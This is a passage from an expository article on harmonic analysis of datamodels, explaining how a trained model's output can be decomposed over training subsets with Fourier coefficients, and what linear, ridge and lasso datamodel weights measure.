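# Harmonic analysis of datamodels: a trained model's output as a function of its training subset

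## What does it mean to treat a model's output as a function of its training subset?

A datamodel is a formula that predicts how a machine-learning model will behave, using only a list of the examples in its training data. Datamodels are a tool for training data attribution, the field that traces a model's outputs back to particular training examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Datamodels* (2022). Later that year, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues applied harmonic analysis to datamodels in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022). Harmonic analysis is the mathematics of splitting a function into simple independent components, much like splitting a sound into frequencies.

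A developer trains a model by running it on examples, such as labelled photographs, and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers on those examples improve. The finished model then labels photographs that were not in the training set. Training on different examples would have produced a different model, which might have labelled the same photographs differently.

Suppose we fix a training set of N examples, a learning algorithm (the type of network and the recipe for training it) and one test example, such as a photograph. We can train a model from scratch on any part of the training set, called a training subset, and measure one number on the result, for instance how confidently the model gives the photograph its correct label. The output function f maps each training subset to its number.

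A subset is easiest to handle mathematically as an inclusion vector, a list of N entries with a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. If N = 5 and the subset contains the second and fifth examples, the vector is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Harmonic analysts often use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which changes only some constants in the formulas.

### Eight subsets, eight models, eight numbers

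With N = 3, the whole function fits in a small table. Suppose the test example is a photograph of a cat, training examples 1 and 2 are near-identical photographs of a similar cat, and example 3 is a photograph of a dog that looks rather like the cats. Three examples have eight subsets, so computing f for all of them requires training eight models. The values of f below are invented. A positive value means the model labels the test photograph correctly, and a larger positive value means it is more confident.

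| Inclusion vector | Examples in the subset | f |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | −1.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | all three | 1.0 |

If the three entries of each vector are coordinates, the eight subsets are the corners of a cube, with one value of f at each corner. An edge joins two corners whose subsets differ by a single example, so moving along an edge means adding or dropping that example and retraining. The cube has twelve edges, four parallel ones for each example. For larger N, the subsets are the 2^N corners (vertices) of a hypercube, with N edges meeting at every corner.

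The effect of adding example 1 varies across its four edges. It raises f by 2.0 when the subset is empty or contains only example 3, but by only 0.5 when example 2 is already present, because a near-duplicate adds little new information. When one example's effect depends on which others are present, this dependence is called an interaction. Example 3 has no interactions in this table, since adding it lowers f by 0.5 along all four of its edges.

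Much of the literature boils an example's effect down to one number, and there are two common ways to do it. The leave-one-out effect is the change in f when one example leaves the full training set. It uses a single edge of the cube, the one that ends at (1, 1, 1). Without example 1, f falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the leave-one-out effect of example 1 is 0.5, if we count a drop on removal as a positive effect. Average influence is the mean change in f when the example switches from out to in, over random choices of the other examples:

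average influence of i = mean of [ f(x with i in) − f(x with i out) ]

If each of the other examples is included with probability one half, all four edges count equally, and example 1 has an average influence of (2.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 1.25, two and a half times its leave-one-out effect. For example 3, both measures are −0.5. Saunshi and colleagues also use "leave-one-out" for the difference at a random subset, which is the quantity averaged above.

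A linear datamodel predicts f with a constant plus one fixed weight for each included example:

g(x) = θ_0 + θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … + θ_N x_N

Each weight θ_i belongs to a training example and is not one of the network's internal weights. The formula's only input is the inclusion vector, so it doesn't use the content of the photographs. Linearity is a strong assumption. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a predictor that adds up fixed scores gives each example the same marginal contribution in every context. In the toy table, θ_1 would have to equal 2.0 on two edges of the cube and 0.5 on the other two. A single number can't equal both, so every linear datamodel gets some corners of the cube wrong. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) still uses the linear form, with the loss on a held-out example (a measure of how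 badly the model does on it) as the output.

### Training is random, and there are too many subsets

The toy table leaves out two difficulties. First, training twice on the same subset produces two different models. The network starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and many training recipes also crop or flip the images at random. The output measured on one model is therefore a draw from a distribution. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes each observed output as an expected output for the subset plus zero-mean noise. The function f is this expected output, the average over random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Saunshi and colleagues treat f as deterministic in this sense and suggest estimating each value by repeating the training about 10 to 50 times.

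So f describes a learning algorithm, and any one network is a sample from what the algorithm produces. The distinction matters because networks that differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same overall accuracy but give different predictions for individual photographs.

The second difficulty is that the hypercube has too many corners to compute f at every one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and therefore 2^50,000 subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Researchers instead train on some random subsets and infer f for the rest.

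Even the leave-one-out effects take a lot of computation, though they need only the full training set and the N subsets that omit one example. With 20 repeats per deletion to reduce noise, CIFAR-10 would require a million training runs. *STRIDE* (2026), which also treats attribution as the study of a function on subsets, calls the exact retraining prohibitive. Random subsets make better use of each run, because a network trained on half the images carries some information about every image, whether it was included or left out. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier estimator based on this idea, which Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used in 2020. It takes a large pool of such networks and subtracts the success rate of those trained without image i from the success rate of those trained with it.

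### The procedure of Ilyas and colleagues

Ilyas and colleagues turned the problem into ordinary supervised learning. Each example is a whole training subset, and its label is the output of the network trained on it.

1. Choose a sampling density p and draw a random subset that contains that fraction of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a fresh network on the subset.
3. Run the network on the test images, and record its margin on each one (defined below) next to the inclusion vector.
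4. Repeat until there are hundreds of thousands of such records, and set some of them aside for checking.
5. For each test image separately, fit a linear function from inclusion vectors to margins.

They did this at densities of 10, 20, 50 and 75 per cent, using a small image classifier called ResNet-9. Optimised code made the experiment feasible by reducing one training run at half density to 17 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. The networks averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy at 50 per cent density and 71.6 per cent at 10 per cent density, compared with 93.0 per cent when trained on all the data. A parallel study used satellite photographs from the Functional Map of the World dataset.

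The same pool of networks serves all 10,000 test images, because each network yields a margin on every one. Each test image has its own output function on the same hypercube, and each trained network gives one noisy value of every function. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted datamodels for the training images. For each training image, they discarded every subset that contained it, so that the datamodel would predict behaviour on an image absent from training.

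An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Because the sum cancels, the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong label, which is how Saunshi and colleagues define it. It is positive exactly when the model is right. If the correct label has probability 0.90 and the most likely wrong label has 0.05, the margin is ln 18, about 2.9. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.0005, it is about 7.6. The probability of the correct label rises by only about 0.1 between these cases because it cannot exceed 1, while the margin more than doubles.

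Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin as the output partly on empirical grounds. The simplest output would be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, but more than 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images were always right or always wrong across all the networks, which leaves no variation to fit. They also trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested, for each image, whether the outputs followed a bell curve, the noise pattern that suits least squares best. Correctness, the probability of the correct label and the usual training loss failed this test for almost every image, while the margin passed. They present the test as a heuristic, and passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. The results about linearity therefore apply to margins and may not carry over to probabilities.

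**Least squares and lasso.** To fit by least squares, take some candidate weights, predict the margin for every subset in the records, square each gap between prediction and record, and average. The best weights are those with the smallest average. With 50,000 weights to set, plain least squares has enough freedom to fit the accidents of particular training runs, and it then predicts poorly on new subsets. Lasso counters this with a penalty on the total size of the weights. For m recorded subsets with margins y_1, …, y_m it minimises

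(1/m) Σ_j [ y_j − g(x_j) ]² + λ ( |θ_1| + … + |θ_N| )

where x_j is the inclusion vector of the j-th subset and λ sets how heavily size counts. An example keeps a nonzero weight only if the weight improves the predictions by more than the penalty costs, so many weights end at exactly zero. The idea behind it is that the outcome on one photograph should depend on a fairly small part of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each test image, from a hundred candidate values, by checking predictions on networks they had kept out of the fit.

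One run per subset is enough for the fitting, noisy as it is. Write a recorded margin as y = f(x) + ε, where ε is the seed noise, with mean zero at every subset. Then

mean of [ y − g(x) ]² = mean of [ f(x) − g(x) ]² + mean of ε²

and the last term does not depend on the weights. The weights that best predict single runs are therefore also the ones that best predict the average over seeds. For checking, where the noise would blur the comparison, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each held-out subset and averaged their margins.

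The later theory assumes a slightly different sampling scheme. Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of a fixed size, 25,000 images at half density. Saunshi and colleagues include each example independently with probability p (the p-biased distribution), so subset size varies. With N = 50,000 and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the size is about 112 images, less than 0.5% of the mean. Independence makes the algebra much simpler, and the two designs probably differ little in practice at this scale.

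### Why a good linear fit was a surprise

The linear datamodels closely predicted the margins of networks trained on fresh random subsets, which is surprising for several reasons. The margin results from hundreds of steps of gradient descent, each dependent on the ones before, through a highly nonlinear network. Near-duplicates, like those in the toy table, should produce interactions throughout the training set. And the formula has only 50,001 adjustable numbers to approximate a function with 2^50,000 values. Ilyas and colleagues said they had very little justification for the linear form beyond its success, and they listed the reason for that success as an open question.

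Saunshi and colleagues note that the fit is good in the least-squares sense, meaning that the squared error is small on average over random subsets at the chosen density. The formula may be badly wrong on a subset that somebody picks on purpose, for example by deleting every cat.

An explanation would seem to require a mathematical theory of networks, datasets and training algorithms, which does not yet exist in adequate form. Saunshi and colleagues avoided the need for one by treating training as a black box. Once the seeds are averaged out, f is a real-valued function on the corners of a hypercube. Mathematicians have a well-developed Fourier analysis for such functions, built mainly for Boolean ones (whose outputs, like their inputs, take only two values). Much of what Saunshi and colleagues prove holds for any such function, so it cannot by itself show that the functions arising from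 real training are nearly linear. For that they needed an additional argument and measurements.

The harmonic analysis of datamodels was meant to answer four questions. The first was why good linear datamodels exist at all. The second was what the fitted weights are, exactly, at any density and with or without a penalty such as lasso's; Ilyas and colleagues had tied them to average influence only at density one half. The third was how to estimate how well the best linear datamodel would fit without fitting it. The fourth was why the effect of deleting several examples together is so often close to the sum of their separate effects, and when it is not.

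## How is such a function split into single-example effects and interactions?

With three training examples, comparing four edges of a cube is enough to reveal the interaction between the two cat photographs, but with 50,000 examples there are too many edges to compare. Harmonic analysis writes f as a sum of terms, one for each set of examples: a constant, a term for each single example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole training set. A single example's term gives its average effect, and a pair's term gives the pair's average effect beyond the effects of its two members.

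Many sums of this kind equal f. Saunshi and colleagues use one from O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014), in which the terms do not overlap. Whether terms overlap depends on how one draws the subsets.

### Overlap and distance between functions

For two functions f and g on the hypercube, the inner product is the mean of f times g over p-biased subsets (each example in independently with probability p):

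⟨f, g⟩ = E[ f(x) g(x) ] = Σ_x p^|x| (1 − p)^(N−|x|) f(x) g(x)

Here |x| is the number of examples in the subset, and the sum runs over all 2^N corners. The inner product is the ordinary dot product of two lists of numbers, except that each corner is weighted by its probability. Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero.

The inner product also defines a distance. The squared distance between f and a prediction g is E[(f(x) − g(x))²], the mean squared error of g over random subsets. Least squares minimises this error, and *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) also uses it to score attributions. The best datamodel of a given form is therefore the function of that form nearest to f, which is easy to find with orthogonal basis functions.

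The raw inclusion variables are not orthogonal. At p = 0.5, the product x_1 x_2 equals 1 on a quarter of all subsets and 0 on the rest, so ⟨x_1, x_2⟩ = 0.25. The constant function 1 also has an inner product of 0.5 with x_1.

### Orthogonal building blocks

The cure is to standardise each variable: subtract its mean p and divide by its standard deviation √(p(1 − p)).

φ_i(x) = (x_i − p) / √(p(1 − p))

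*A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (Chang, 2025) defines φ_i as √((1 − p)/p) if example i is in the subset and −√(p/(1 − p)) if it is not. At p = 0.5 these values are +1 and −1. At p = 0.1 they are 3 and −1/3, so the rarer event gets the larger absolute value. At every p, φ_i has mean 0 and variance 1. Standardising entry i of the ±1 inclusion vector gives the same φ_i.

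For a set S of examples, multiply the standardised variables of its members:

φ_S(x) = product of φ_i(x) over all i in S

The empty set gets the constant function 1, so there are 2^N functions, one for each set. They are orthonormal, which means that each has squared length 1 and any two different ones are orthogonal. In the product of φ_S and φ_T, an example in both sets contributes a factor φ_i², and an example in only one of them contributes a factor φ_i. Because the examples enter the subset independently, the mean of the product is the product of the factors' means. Each φ_i² has mean 1 and each lone φ_i has mean 0. The mean of the product is therefore 1 if S and T are the same set, since every factor is a square, and 0 if they differ, since at least one factor is a lone φ_i.

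These 2^N functions are nonzero and orthogonal, so none of them is a linear combination of the others. A function on the hypercube has 2^N free values, so these functions form a basis, and every function on the hypercube is a linear combination of them. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) credits this basis to Bahadur.

### The expansion and its masses

Every output function therefore has one and only one expansion

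f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) φ_S(x)

and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient is an average. If we multiply both sides by φ_S and take the mean over random subsets, orthogonality removes every term on the right except one, which leaves

f̂(S) = E[ f(x) φ_S(x) ]

The coefficient for the empty set is the mean of f. Each coefficient is an average over p-biased subsets, so it depends on p as well as f. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) notes that changing the input distribution changes a function's expansion.

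Squaring the expansion and averaging gives Parseval's identity. The cross terms vanish for the same reason as before, and

E[ f(x)² ] = Σ_S f̂(S)²

This is Pythagoras' theorem in 2^N dimensions. Subtracting the squared mean, f̂(∅)², from both sides leaves the variance of f on the left and the sum over all nonempty sets on the right.

The degree of a coefficient is the number of examples in its set. Adding up the squared coefficients of one degree gives the degree-k mass:

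B_k = Σ f̂(S)² over all sets S of k examples

variance of f = B_1 + B_2 + … + B_N

O'Donnell calls B_k the weight at degree k, but this report uses "mass" to avoid confusion with datamodel weights. Variance here means how much f varies from one random subset to another, and none of the masses includes seed noise. The masses are in squared units of the output. They always add up to 1 for a function whose only values are +1 and −1, but their total can vary for a margin, so they have to be divided by that total before comparing two test images.

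B_1 is the variance from single-example effects, and the terms from B_2 upwards are the variance from interactions. With N = 50,000 there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so B_2 can be large even if every pairwise coefficient is tiny. A function can be simple in two separate ways. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) calls it sparse if most of its coefficients are close to zero, and low-degree if the large ones belong to small sets. A linear datamodel fitted with lasso relies on both properties.

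### Two examples that work only together

When N = 2 and p = 0.5, each of the four subsets has probability one quarter. Suppose the output is 1 if both examples are in the subset and 0 otherwise, as it might be for a test question that a model answers correctly only after training on two separate facts.

| Inclusion vector | f | φ_1 | φ_2 | φ_1 φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
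| (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

To get a coefficient, multiply the f column by the matching φ column and average. Only the last row has a nonzero f, and every φ in that row is +1, so each average is 1/4. The constant's coefficient is the plain average of f, also 1/4. All four coefficients equal 0.25:

f = 0.25 + 0.25 φ_1 + 0.25 φ_2 + 0.25 φ_1 φ_2

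At (1, 1) the terms add up to 1, and at each of the other corners two positive terms cancel two negative ones. The mean of f² is 0.25, which equals the sum of the four squared coefficients, each 0.0625. The masses are B_0 = 0.0625, B_1 = 0.125 and B_2 = 0.0625. The variance is B_1 + B_2 = 0.1875, and one third of it comes from the interaction.

The degree-1 terms measure average effects, and on average each example helps: f is always 0 if example 1 is out, and is 1 half the time if it is in. The interaction's share is therefore only part of the total, even though neither example does anything alone and everyday language would call the whole effect an interaction. Keeping only the constant and the two single-example terms gives −0.25 + 0.5 x_1 + 0.5 x_2. This formula predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 at the four corners. It is off by 0.25 at each one, so its mean squared error is 0.0625,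 the same as B_2.

No other linear formula has a lower error at this density. The error of any candidate g is E[(f − g)²], which by Parseval's identity is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients of f and g. A linear g has no coefficients above degree 1, so its error always includes the sum of f's squared coefficients above that degree. The remaining differences are all zero only when g has the same coefficients as f up to degree 1. The same argument works for formulas that include pairs, triples, or sets up to any other size.

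The toy table with the two cats and the dog can be split the same way. At p = 0.5, its mean is 0.375. Each cat photograph has a coefficient of 0.625, the dog has −0.25, the pair of cats has −0.375, and all other coefficients are zero. Interaction accounts for exactly one seventh of the variance. The pair coefficient is negative because the near-duplicates are substitutes, whereas it was positive in the two-fact example because each fact makes the other more useful.

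Interactions don't have to begin with pairs. O'Donnell's running examples include the majority function on three inputs. As a training outcome, this would be an output of +1 if at least two of three relevant examples are in the subset and −1 otherwise. At p = 0.5 the expansion is

f = 0.5 φ_1 + 0.5 φ_2 + 0.5 φ_3 − 0.5 φ_1 φ_2 φ_3

so B_1 = 0.75, B_2 = 0 and B_3 = 0.25. Example 1 changes the output only if exactly one of the other two is present, which is plainly an interaction. But averaged over example 3, its effect is the same whether example 2 is in or out, and so the pairwise coefficient is zero. A researcher who tested only for pairs would find nothing.

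The extreme case is parity, where the output is +1 if the number of included examples is even and −1 if it is odd. At p = 0.5, all of its mass is at degree N, so the best linear formula is the constant zero. It would be very strange for a neural network's margin to behave this way, but the mathematics so far doesn't rule it out.

### Why not use plain products of 0s and 1s?

There is a more obvious way to write f as a sum over sets, with no standardising at all:

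f(x) = Σ_S m(S) × (product of x_i over all i in S)

The numbers m(S) are called Möbius coefficients. The two-example function is just x_1 x_2, so it has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, where the Fourier expansion needed four. The toy table becomes

f = −1 + 2 x_1 + 2 x_2 − 0.5 x_3 − 1.5 x_1 x_2

The Möbius form is easy to read. An empty training set gives −1, either cat photograph alone adds 2, and the second cat adds 1.5 less than the first. The coefficients also do not depend on p. If we knew f at every corner and only wanted to describe it, the Möbius form would often be the better choice.

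The Möbius form can approximate a function poorly when we drop terms. Products of 0s and 1s overlap (at p = 0.5, x_1 and x_1 x_2 have an inner product of 0.25), so the single-example terms could capture part of the pair term's effect, but only if we refit their coefficients after deleting the pair. If we drop x_1 x_2 from the two-example function without refitting, the prediction is 0 everywhere. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which is four times that of the best linear formula and higher than the 0.1875 from always predicting the mean. In the toy table, the truncated Möbius form predicts 3.0 for the subset that contains only the two cats, where the true value is 1.5.

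The formula for a Möbius coefficient shows where the trouble comes from:

m(S) = Σ over subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T)

where f(T) is the output after training on T and nothing else. For one CIFAR-10 image, m is therefore the margin of a network trained on a single photograph minus the margin of a network trained on none. For a pair, the largest training set involved has two photographs. Such numbers have little to do with what the image does among 25,000 others. The Fourier coefficient averages over exactly those larger subsets.

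Measurement error is a further problem for Möbius coefficients. Suppose every value of f has an independent error with variance s². In the two-example case, the Möbius coefficient of example 1 is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), with error variance 2s². The best linear formula averages the change along both of example 1's edges, which halves the error variance to s². There is no such gain for the pair term, because both expansions compute it from the same four values. With more examples, the Fourier approach averages over more edges, while the Möbius coefficient of a single example still uses only one. A Möbius coefficient for ten examples adds and subtracts 1,024 values of f, so its error variance is 1,024 s².

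Kang and colleagues study a related problem in which the hypercube's coordinates are the words or sentences of a prompt, and a language model's output changes as some of them are masked. They report that a 2024 algorithm based on the Möbius transform failed in practice because the non-orthogonal basis amplified noise, so they chose the Fourier basis.

### The older statistical version

Statisticians had a decomposition of this kind long before anyone trained a neural network on half a dataset. Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1948, to divide a function's variance among its input variables and their interactions. O'Donnell lists its other names, which include the Efron–Stein decomposition and the ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance"). For independent inputs, the component that belongs to a set S is

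f_S(x) = Σ over subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[ f | x_T ]

where E[f | x_T] is the mean of f when we fix the entries in T and draw all the others at random. The signs are the same as in the Möbius formula. The only change is in the examples outside T: Möbius leaves them out of training, and Hoeffding averages over them.

In the two-example function, the overall mean is 0.25. Given that example 1 is in, the mean is 0.5, so its component is +0.25 when it is in and −0.25 when it is out, which is 0.25 φ_1 again. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, state that the two decompositions match exactly at p = 0.5, and O'Donnell proves a general version for independent inputs that covers every other p. Hoeffding's formula needs no choice of basis, so the split into single effects and interactions does not depend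 on how we standardised the variables.

This decomposition requires independent inputs, though. Ferrere and colleagues extend it to dependent inputs, where components generally overlap again. Each component stays orthogonal only to functions of some but not all of its own variables. The fixed-size subsets that Ilyas and colleagues drew are slightly dependent, since including one image leaves a little less room for the others. With 25,000 images out of 50,000, the correlation between any two inclusion variables is −1/49,999, which is far too small to matter for a single pair.

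Fixing the subset size also means that, without a penalty, the data determine the datamodel weights only up to a common shift. Every such subset satisfies x_1 + … + x_N = 25,000, so adding any constant c to all the weights and subtracting 25,000 c from θ_0 leaves the predictions unchanged. Sampling each example independently removes this ambiguity.

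## What do the weights of a linear datamodel measure?

The best linear approximation to f keeps the mean and the single-example terms of the Fourier expansion and drops the rest. Those terms use standardised variables, while a datamodel puts its weights on plain 0s and 1s. Theorem 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues converts one form into the other. If each example enters the subset independently with probability p, the datamodel with the smallest mean squared error has

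θ_i = f̂({i}) / √(p(1 − p))

θ_0 = f̂(∅) − p (θ_1 + … + θ_N)

and its mean squared error is B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N, which is exactly the mass of the interactions.

The proof is short. Write v for p(1 − p), the variance of one inclusion variable. Since φ_i = (x_i − p)/√v, we can replace x_i by p + √v φ_i in any linear datamodel g:

g(x) = [θ_0 + p (θ_1 + … + θ_N)] + √v θ_1 φ_1(x) + … + √v θ_N φ_N(x)

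This is the Fourier expansion of g. Its constant is the bracket, and its coefficient on φ_i is √v θ_i. Parseval's identity again turns the mean squared error into squared differences between coefficients:

E[(f − g)²] = [θ_0 + p Σ θ_i − f̂(∅)]² + Σ [√v θ_i − f̂({i})]² + B_2 + … + B_N

The weights in the theorem make every square zero, and no choice of weights changes the masses at the end. Geometrically, the best datamodel is the perpendicular projection of f onto the linear functions, and the error is the squared length of the difference between f and this projection.

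In the toy table with two cats and a dog, the single-example coefficients at p = 0.5 were 0.625, 0.625 and −0.25. Dividing by √v = 0.5 gives weights of 1.25, 1.25 and −0.5, and the intercept is 0.375 − 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.625. This datamodel is off by exactly 0.375 on each of the eight subsets, so its mean squared error is 0.141, the square of the one pairwise coefficient. The intercept differs from the output of a model trained on nothing, which was −1.0, because the datamodel is fit to all eight subsets and need not match any one of them exactly.

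Nothing in the theorem requires f to be close to linear. It applies just as well to the parity function.

### The weight as an average effect

The cats' weight of 1.25 is the same number as their average influence. The two always agree. When example i switches from out to in, φ_i rises from −√(p/(1 − p)) to √((1 − p)/p), a jump of 1/√v. Terms of the expansion that don't involve i stay as they were, which leaves

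f(x with i in) − f(x with i out) = (1/√v) × Σ f̂(S) φ_{S without i}(x), over all sets S that contain i

We now average over the other examples. Every φ on the right has mean zero except the one for S = {i}, where removing i leaves the empty set and φ is the constant 1. The average is therefore f̂({i})/√v, which is θ_i.

The same formula also gives the information that the average throws away. The effect of example i varies from one subset to another, and by Parseval its variance is

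(1/v) × Σ f̂(S)², over all sets S of two or more examples that contain i

For the first cat photograph, the variance is 4 × 0.141 ≈ 0.5625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.75. The four effects were 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.75 away from the weight. The dog belongs to no interaction, so its variance is zero and its weight equals its effect in every context.

An example can have a large effect on the output even if its weight is zero. In the parity function with two examples, adding the first raises the output by 2 if the second is present and lowers it by 2 if the second is absent. At p = 0.5 these effects average to zero, and the same is true for the second example, so the datamodel gives both a weight of zero.

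An example's effect can vary considerably between contexts even when the datamodel predicts well. Suppose the datamodel explains 90 per cent of the variance of f, and the other 10 per cent comes entirely from pairs of examples. The variances of all N effects add up to 2 B_2 / v, because each pair counts twice, once for each member. The squared weights add up to B_1 / v. The ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and its square root is 0.47, so a typical example's effect varies between contexts by nearly half the size of a typical weight. If the missing 10 per cent came from sets of ten examples, the variation would be slightly larger than the weights. A good fit is evidence about outputs on random subsets, but much weaker evidence about what one example does in one particular subset.

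The weight θ_i is the model's mean output when example i is in the training subset minus its mean output when i is left out. Some papers instead compare the output before and after deleting i from a random subset. Deletion changes nothing if the subset did not contain i, which happens with probability 1 − p, so on average it lowers the output by p θ_i. By the same reasoning, adding i to a random subset raises the output by (1 − p) θ_i on average. At p = 0.5, both changes are half the weight.

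### What ridge and lasso do to the weights

Researchers rarely use the plain least-squares weights. Lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, while ridge regression penalises their squares by adding λ(θ_1² + … + θ_N²) to the mean squared error. The effect of either penalty is easy to work out because the basis is orthogonal.

Let θ*_i be the unpenalised weight. The intercept carries no penalty, so it can always adjust to make the first square in the error formula zero. What remains is a separate problem for each example, in one unknown:

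minimise v (θ_i − θ*_i)² + penalty on θ_i

**Ridge.** Setting the derivative to zero gives 2v(θ_i − θ*_i) + 2λθ_i = 0, so

θ_i = θ*_i × v / (v + λ)

Every weight shrinks by the same factor.

**Lasso.** If θ*_i is positive, the derivative at a positive θ_i is 2v(θ_i − θ*_i) + λ, which vanishes at θ*_i − λ/(2v). If that value is negative, the best choice is zero. Negative weights behave the same way with the signs reversed, so

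θ_i = sign(θ*_i) × max( |θ*_i| − λ/(2v), 0 )

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Each weight moves towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. In the toy example v = 0.25, so a ridge penalty with λ = 0.0625 multiplies every weight by 0.8, and a lasso penalty with λ = 0.3 moves every weight towards zero by 0.6.

| | No penalty | Ridge, λ = 0.0625 | Lasso, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
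| Weight of each cat | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Weight of the dog | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Intercept | −0.625 | −0.425 | −0.275 |
| Mean squared error | 0.141 | 0.174 | 0.383 |

Ridge preserves the ratios between weights, so it doesn't affect how examples rank or compare. Lasso changes the ratios and sets the dog's weight to zero, even though adding the dog lowers the output by 0.5 in every context, the most consistent effect in the table. A zero in a lasso datamodel therefore means that the average effect is smaller in magnitude than the threshold, and the nonzero weights understate the effects they measure.

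Both penalties make the error worse here because we know f exactly, so there is no noise for them to suppress.

The threshold also depends on the density. It is 2λ at p = 0.5 and about 5.6λ at p = 0.1, so the same λ prunes far more heavily when the subsets are small.

The two near-duplicate cat photographs have equal weights even when the datamodel is fitted with lasso. Lasso often keeps one of two nearly identical predictors and drops the other, but the predictors here are the inclusion variables, which are independent however similar the photographs are.

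### The same number without a regression

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated an image's influence without a regression, by subtracting the success rate of networks trained without the image from that of networks trained with it.

Under independent inclusion this difference is the datamodel weight. The coefficient f̂({i}) is the mean of f times φ_i, and φ_i takes only two values, so we can split the mean into subsets with i and subsets without it:

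f̂({i}) = p √((1 − p)/p) E[f | i in] − (1 − p) √(p/(1 − p)) E[f | i out]

Both factors simplify to √v. Dividing by √v leaves E[f | i in] − E[f | i out], the difference between the two averages. As in any randomised experiment, a coin toss decided whether example i was in, so the other examples have the same distribution in both groups and cannot bias the comparison. Ilyas and colleagues note that this quantity is called the average treatment effect in causal inference.

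*TRAK* (2023) describes datamodels as a regularised version of these influence estimates. It uses this connection to justify training each of the models its attribution method averages over on a different random subset. Karchmer and colleagues likewise credit Saunshi and colleagues with proving that datamodels and influence estimates are essentially equivalent in theory.

Part of this was known before the harmonic analysis. Saunshi and colleagues credit the case p = 1/2 with a ridge penalty to Ilyas and colleagues, citing Lemma 2 of *Datamodels*. Lemma 1 of *Datamodels* is a closely related result for plain least squares. In that lemma, the subsets are random and contain exactly half the training set, each example is coded as +1 if included and −1 if not, and the output is correctness. As the number of subsets grows, the regression weights approach half the influence estimates, apart from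 a factor of 1 + 2/N. They are half because including an example changes its code by two units, from −1 to +1.

The proof of Lemma 1 has a gap because it inverts a matrix that has no inverse. Every inclusion vector for a half-size subset has as many +1s as −1s, so its entries sum to zero, and least squares has many solutions instead of one. The result still holds for the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, if N/(N − 1) replaces 1 + 2/N. The ridge solution approaches this one as λ shrinks towards zero, so a version with ridge avoids the problem.

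Differences of averages and lasso estimate the same weights, but they can perform very differently on a finite number of runs, so they shouldn't be treated as interchangeable in an experiment. Ilyas and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 trained networks and margins as the output. When they used the differences of averages as datamodel weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.213, and the mean squared error was 2.05. With the same number of networks, lasso had a rank correlation of 0.320 and a mean squared error of 1.38. When they used correctness instead of margins, the rank correlation for the differences of averages was only 0.053.

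Feldman and Zhang also checked whether their averages are relevant to ordinary training on all the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they picked out 1,015 pairs in which a training image raised the success rate on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They also required that the network largely memorise the training image's label, meaning that it would often get the image wrong if it hadn't trained on it. They trained 100 networks on the full training set and 100 without the training images in those pairs. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and those test images accounted for nearly all of the drop. Averages over subsets with 70 per cent of the data had therefore identified images that also mattered when training on the full set. Because Feldman and Zhang removed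 all the images at once, the experiment supports the estimates as a group but doesn't test any single one.

### An older result about voting and coalitions

Game theorists proved the core of the theorem thirty years before anyone applied it to datamodels. In a cooperative game, each coalition of players has a worth, which is a single number. The function f defines such a game, with training examples as the players and the output after training as the worth. A player's Banzhaf index is the mean change in worth when that player joins a coalition of the others, with all such coalitions weighted equally. For a training example, this is the average influence at p = 0.5.

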